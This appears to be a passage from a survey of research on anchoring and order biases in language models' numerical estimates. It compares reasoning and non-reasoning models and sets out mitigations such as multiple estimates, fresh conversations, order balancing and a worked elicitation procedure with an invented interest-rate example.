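The most direct test of whether extra reasoning reduces anchoring is Kraishan's *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (October 2026), which gave seven models from four companies 30 managerial scenarios covering six biases. The scenarios came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), a benchmark in which models estimate a percentage on an 11-point scale. Five of the scenarios test anchoring, and each has one version in which the model only gives its estimate and another in which it first compares the quantity with a supplied number.

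Kraishan collected ten answers to each version at each reasoning setting and calculated

anchoring score = (average option with anchor − average option without) / (number of options − 1)

with the sign set so that a positive score means a shift towards the anchor. The average score was 0.163, or about 16 percentage points on a scale from 0% to 100%. Every model had a positive average.

The reasoning models had limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 reasoning tokens, but they often exceeded these limits or used far fewer tokens than allowed. The table shows the average number they used.

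| Token limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Kraishan compared the scores with the number of tokens used and found no reliable relation for anchoring or any of the other five biases. The result covers only short reasoning, up to about 3,400 tokens. The experiment also had only five anchoring scenarios, so it could have missed a moderate reduction in anchoring.

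A third version of the anchoring scenarios added an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered the score in all five scenarios, by an average of 0.015 (p = 0.057), which falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. A sign test on five scenarios can't reach that threshold, because even perfect agreement gives p = 2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.063. The bigger limitation is that restating the anchor removed only about 1.5 of the 16 points. In DeepSeek-V3, the score rose. Kraishan also didn't add the instruction to the version without an anchor, so the instruction itself may have changed the estimates.

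Huang and colleagues found a seemingly opposite pattern, in which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions where the anchoring was mild. The two results are compatible, since a model may mention the anchor unprompted because it is using it.

### Why do other studies find reasoning models less anchored?

In SynAnchors, the two reasoning models had the lowest anchoring indices. Takenami and colleagues simulated negotiations over 161 products from an online marketplace and also reported less anchoring in reasoning models. They told the seller to open with a price above its target, and in one condition they told the buyer about this tactic. The next table shows how much worse the buyer's final price became, as a share of the gap between the two sides' target prices.

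| Buyer | Not told about the tactic | Told about the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 22% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 28% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 | 29% | 14% |
| QwQ (reasoning, based on Qwen2.5) | 18% | 0% |

QwQ lost less than Qwen2.5 in both conditions, but o1 did better than GPT-4o only when it was told about the tactic. In one apartment negotiation, the seller opened at $2,850, and GPT-4o settled at $2,400, while o1 kept pushing for a lower price and settled at $1,950. The lower price may reflect better bargaining more than resistance to the anchor, because an opening price can influence even a buyer who haggles well.

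Differences in the tasks could explain much of the disagreement with Kraishan. On a factual question, such as a pelican's weight, reasoning can help the model work out an answer and become more certain of it. Owusu and Feldman found that models that are certain of their answer resist anchors. In a negotiation, reasoning can help the buyer plan its next offer. A managerial scenario gives the model less to recall or calculate.

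The choice of models also matters. The reasoning models in SynAnchors had no closely matched counterparts without reasoning, whereas Kraishan compared models within each family and, for Claude and GPT-5.1, compared the same model with reasoning on and off.

The studies also measured different things. Kraishan's main comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models combined all six biases, and the reasoning models scored 0.031 higher on average (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074). On anchoring alone, however, a reasoning model, Qwen3, had the lowest average score (0.11), and Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning had the highest (0.20). Kraishan's data are therefore consistent with reasoning models being somewhat less anchored, even though longer reasoning had no visible benefit.

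### Supplying anchors from both sides

Lou and Sun recommend collecting hints from many angles so that no single hint dominates. This is good advice for any estimate if the hints are real evidence, but it works only under a narrow condition if they are arbitrary numbers.

Suppose a model would answer m without an anchor and gives weight w to the average of the anchors, ā. Its answer is then

m + w(ā − m)

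Suppose the model's answer without anchors, m, is 30%, and the weight it gives to the average of the anchors, w, is 0.4. Anchors of 10% and 50% average 30%, so the answer stays at 30%. Anchors of 40% and 80% average 60%, so the answer rises to 42%. This is closer to m than the 50% that the 80% anchor alone would produce, but it is still 12 points too high. The anchors cancel only if their average equals m, which the user doesn't know.

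Fixed anchors can also make the answers look too consistent. In this example, an SD of 6 points between repeated answers would shrink to 3.6, because the anchors supply 40% of every answer. Real models may also weigh high and low anchors unequally. Owusu and Feldman's instruction-tuned models moved towards high anchors much more reliably than towards low ones.

### Asking for several estimates

Averaging several guesses from one person can improve accuracy. In November 2026, Jhang tested a similar idea on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two settings. The models gave either a single estimate or five estimates with weights that added up to 1, which Jhang combined into a weighted average.

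For example, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the probability that a keen birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. It gave 2% when asked for a single estimate, and 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5% when asked for five, with a weighted average of 1.9%.

The effect of this format depended on both the bias and the model:

| Test | Change with five estimates instead of one |
|---|---|
| Random anchors | Anchoring index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B and rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b |
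| Confirming an outcome the prompt has just revealed | Error rose by 10.7 points in gpt-oss-120b and fell by 4.2 in Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Combining a test result with how common a condition is | Error rose by 1.0 point in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.6 in Qwen3-8B, and fell slightly in GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Rating two things together as likelier than one of them | No reliable change |
| Favouring the status quo or a default | No reliable change |

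Jhang did not formally test the two changes in anchoring, but they may have a common explanation. If Qwen3-8B usually copies the anchor, asking for four more numbers makes it produce some that aren't copies, which reduces the anchor's effect. If gpt-oss-120b usually recalls the right answer, the extra numbers may include values closer to the anchor.

In a later experiment, Jhang found that asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2.1 to 3.9 points. The request itself caused the increase, since averaging the estimates with those weights instead of equally changed the errors by less than 0.1 points.

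Five estimates in one reply are not independent. Five separate calls avoid this, and averaging their answers reduces sampling noise. If single answers have a standard deviation of 6 points, the average of five has a standard deviation of 2.7. But averaging does not reduce the effect of an anchor that appears in all five prompts.

### Starting a fresh conversation

Starting a fresh conversation removes the influence of history, because text that isn't in the input can't affect the answer. Kapetanovic and colleagues call leaving out irrelevant earlier scores the direct safeguard for models used as judges. A fresh conversation doesn't remove an anchor in the question itself, and it fails if the software adds saved notes from earlier chats.

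Clearing the conversation history also removes facts the user supplied, corrections to the model's misunderstandings and any sound reasoning it had worked through. The model can no longer keep related answers consistent or, as in Marks and Vollberg's experiment, use its earlier ratings as reference points.

Users can avoid some of this loss by copying the relevant facts into the new prompt. Suppose a conversation contains the governor's announcement of a rate cut, a correction to the date of the meeting and the model's earlier estimate of 30%. The new prompt should include the announcement and the correct date but leave out the estimate. Copying facts from the original messages is safer than using a summary by the model, which may favour the facts that supported its first estimate.

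Reasoning is harder to separate from the estimate. A table of past rate decisions is worth keeping because the model can use it to reach a different conclusion, but a paragraph arguing that a cut is unlikely can anchor the next answer even if it contains no number. Deleting only the model's replies is a compromise, but in the experiments on split tasks it helped some models and tasks and harmed others.

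### Balancing the order

When the order of the evidence carries no information, users can ask the question in different orders and average the answers. For two pieces of evidence, the answers can be written as

answer in order AB = t + b + e

answer in order BA = t + b − e

where t is the answer the model would give without any order effect, e is the part that changes sign when the order is reversed, and b is a shift that both orders share. The average is t + b, so averaging removes e and leaves b.

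Suppose the correct value, t, is 50%. If the two orders give 56% and 44%, the effect is symmetric and the average is correct. If they give 62% and 47%, the average is 54.5%, which is 4.5 points too high. The user sees only the two answers, so they can calculate the difference between the orders but not the shift that affects both.

Such shared shifts can be large, as in the criminal cases that Bessis and colleagues tested. Averaged over both orders, GPT-4o's guilt rating was about 4.2 out of 10 without an intermediate rating and 5.1 with one. Balancing the order would not have removed this gap. For GPT-5.2, the gap was only about 0.1.

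Whether the effect of order is symmetric also depends on the scale. If one order raises a 90% estimate by 1 in log-odds and the other lowers it by 1, the two answers are 96.1% and 76.8%, which average 86.4%. Averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 90%. Calculating both averages is useful for probabilities near 0% or 100%, because it shows whether the choice of scale matters.

Testing every order quickly becomes impractical as the number of items grows, but a few well-chosen orders can balance the most important features. With four items, in the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, each item appears once in every position and once directly after every other item. With more items, users can shuffle the order at random for each call.

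### A procedure for eliciting one number

The following steps combine the precautions with the best support and measure what remains.

1. **Fix the wording.** Specify the quantity, the date, the unit and the answer format, and remove any number that isn't evidence. Decide in advance what to do with unusable replies. Jhang allowed one retry and kept the first valid answer.
2. **Repeat the question in fresh conversations.** Use the same model and settings each time, and at least ten calls for each version of the prompt.
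3. **Vary the order and framing.** Put the evidence in at least two orders. Ask for the probability of the event in half of the calls and the probability that it won't happen in the other half, then subtract the second kind of answer from 100%.
4. **Add the history of interest.** Ask the same questions after the conversation whose effect matters, and after a neutral one of similar length. Mix these calls with the fresh ones, and give every version the same relevant facts. The history should match real use, because Cohen and Hage-Youssef found that a suggested price had different effects before and after the model's own answer.
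5. **Report the spread with the mean.** Give the variation between repeats, the differences between versions and the shift after the history, with an interval for that shift.

In an invented example, a user asks for the probability of an interest rate cut. Each figure below is the average of ten repeated answers, which have a standard deviation of 6 points. The neutral conversation, which is not shown, gives the same averages as the fresh conversations.

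| Version of the question | Fresh conversation | After the history |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a cut, jobs report first | 36% | 41% |
| Probability of a cut, inflation figures first | 32% | 37% |
| 100% minus the probability of no cut, jobs report first | 30% | 33% |
| 100% minus the probability of no cut, inflation figures first | 26% | 29% |
| Average | 31% | 35% |

The user would report an estimate of 31%, with a standard deviation of 6 points between repeats and a range of 26% to 36% between versions. The history raised the estimate by 4 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 6.6 for these four versions. Sampling noise alone puts a margin of only about 2 points either side of the 31%. Reporting just that margin would make the estimate look much more stable than it is, because it leaves out the 10-point range between versions.
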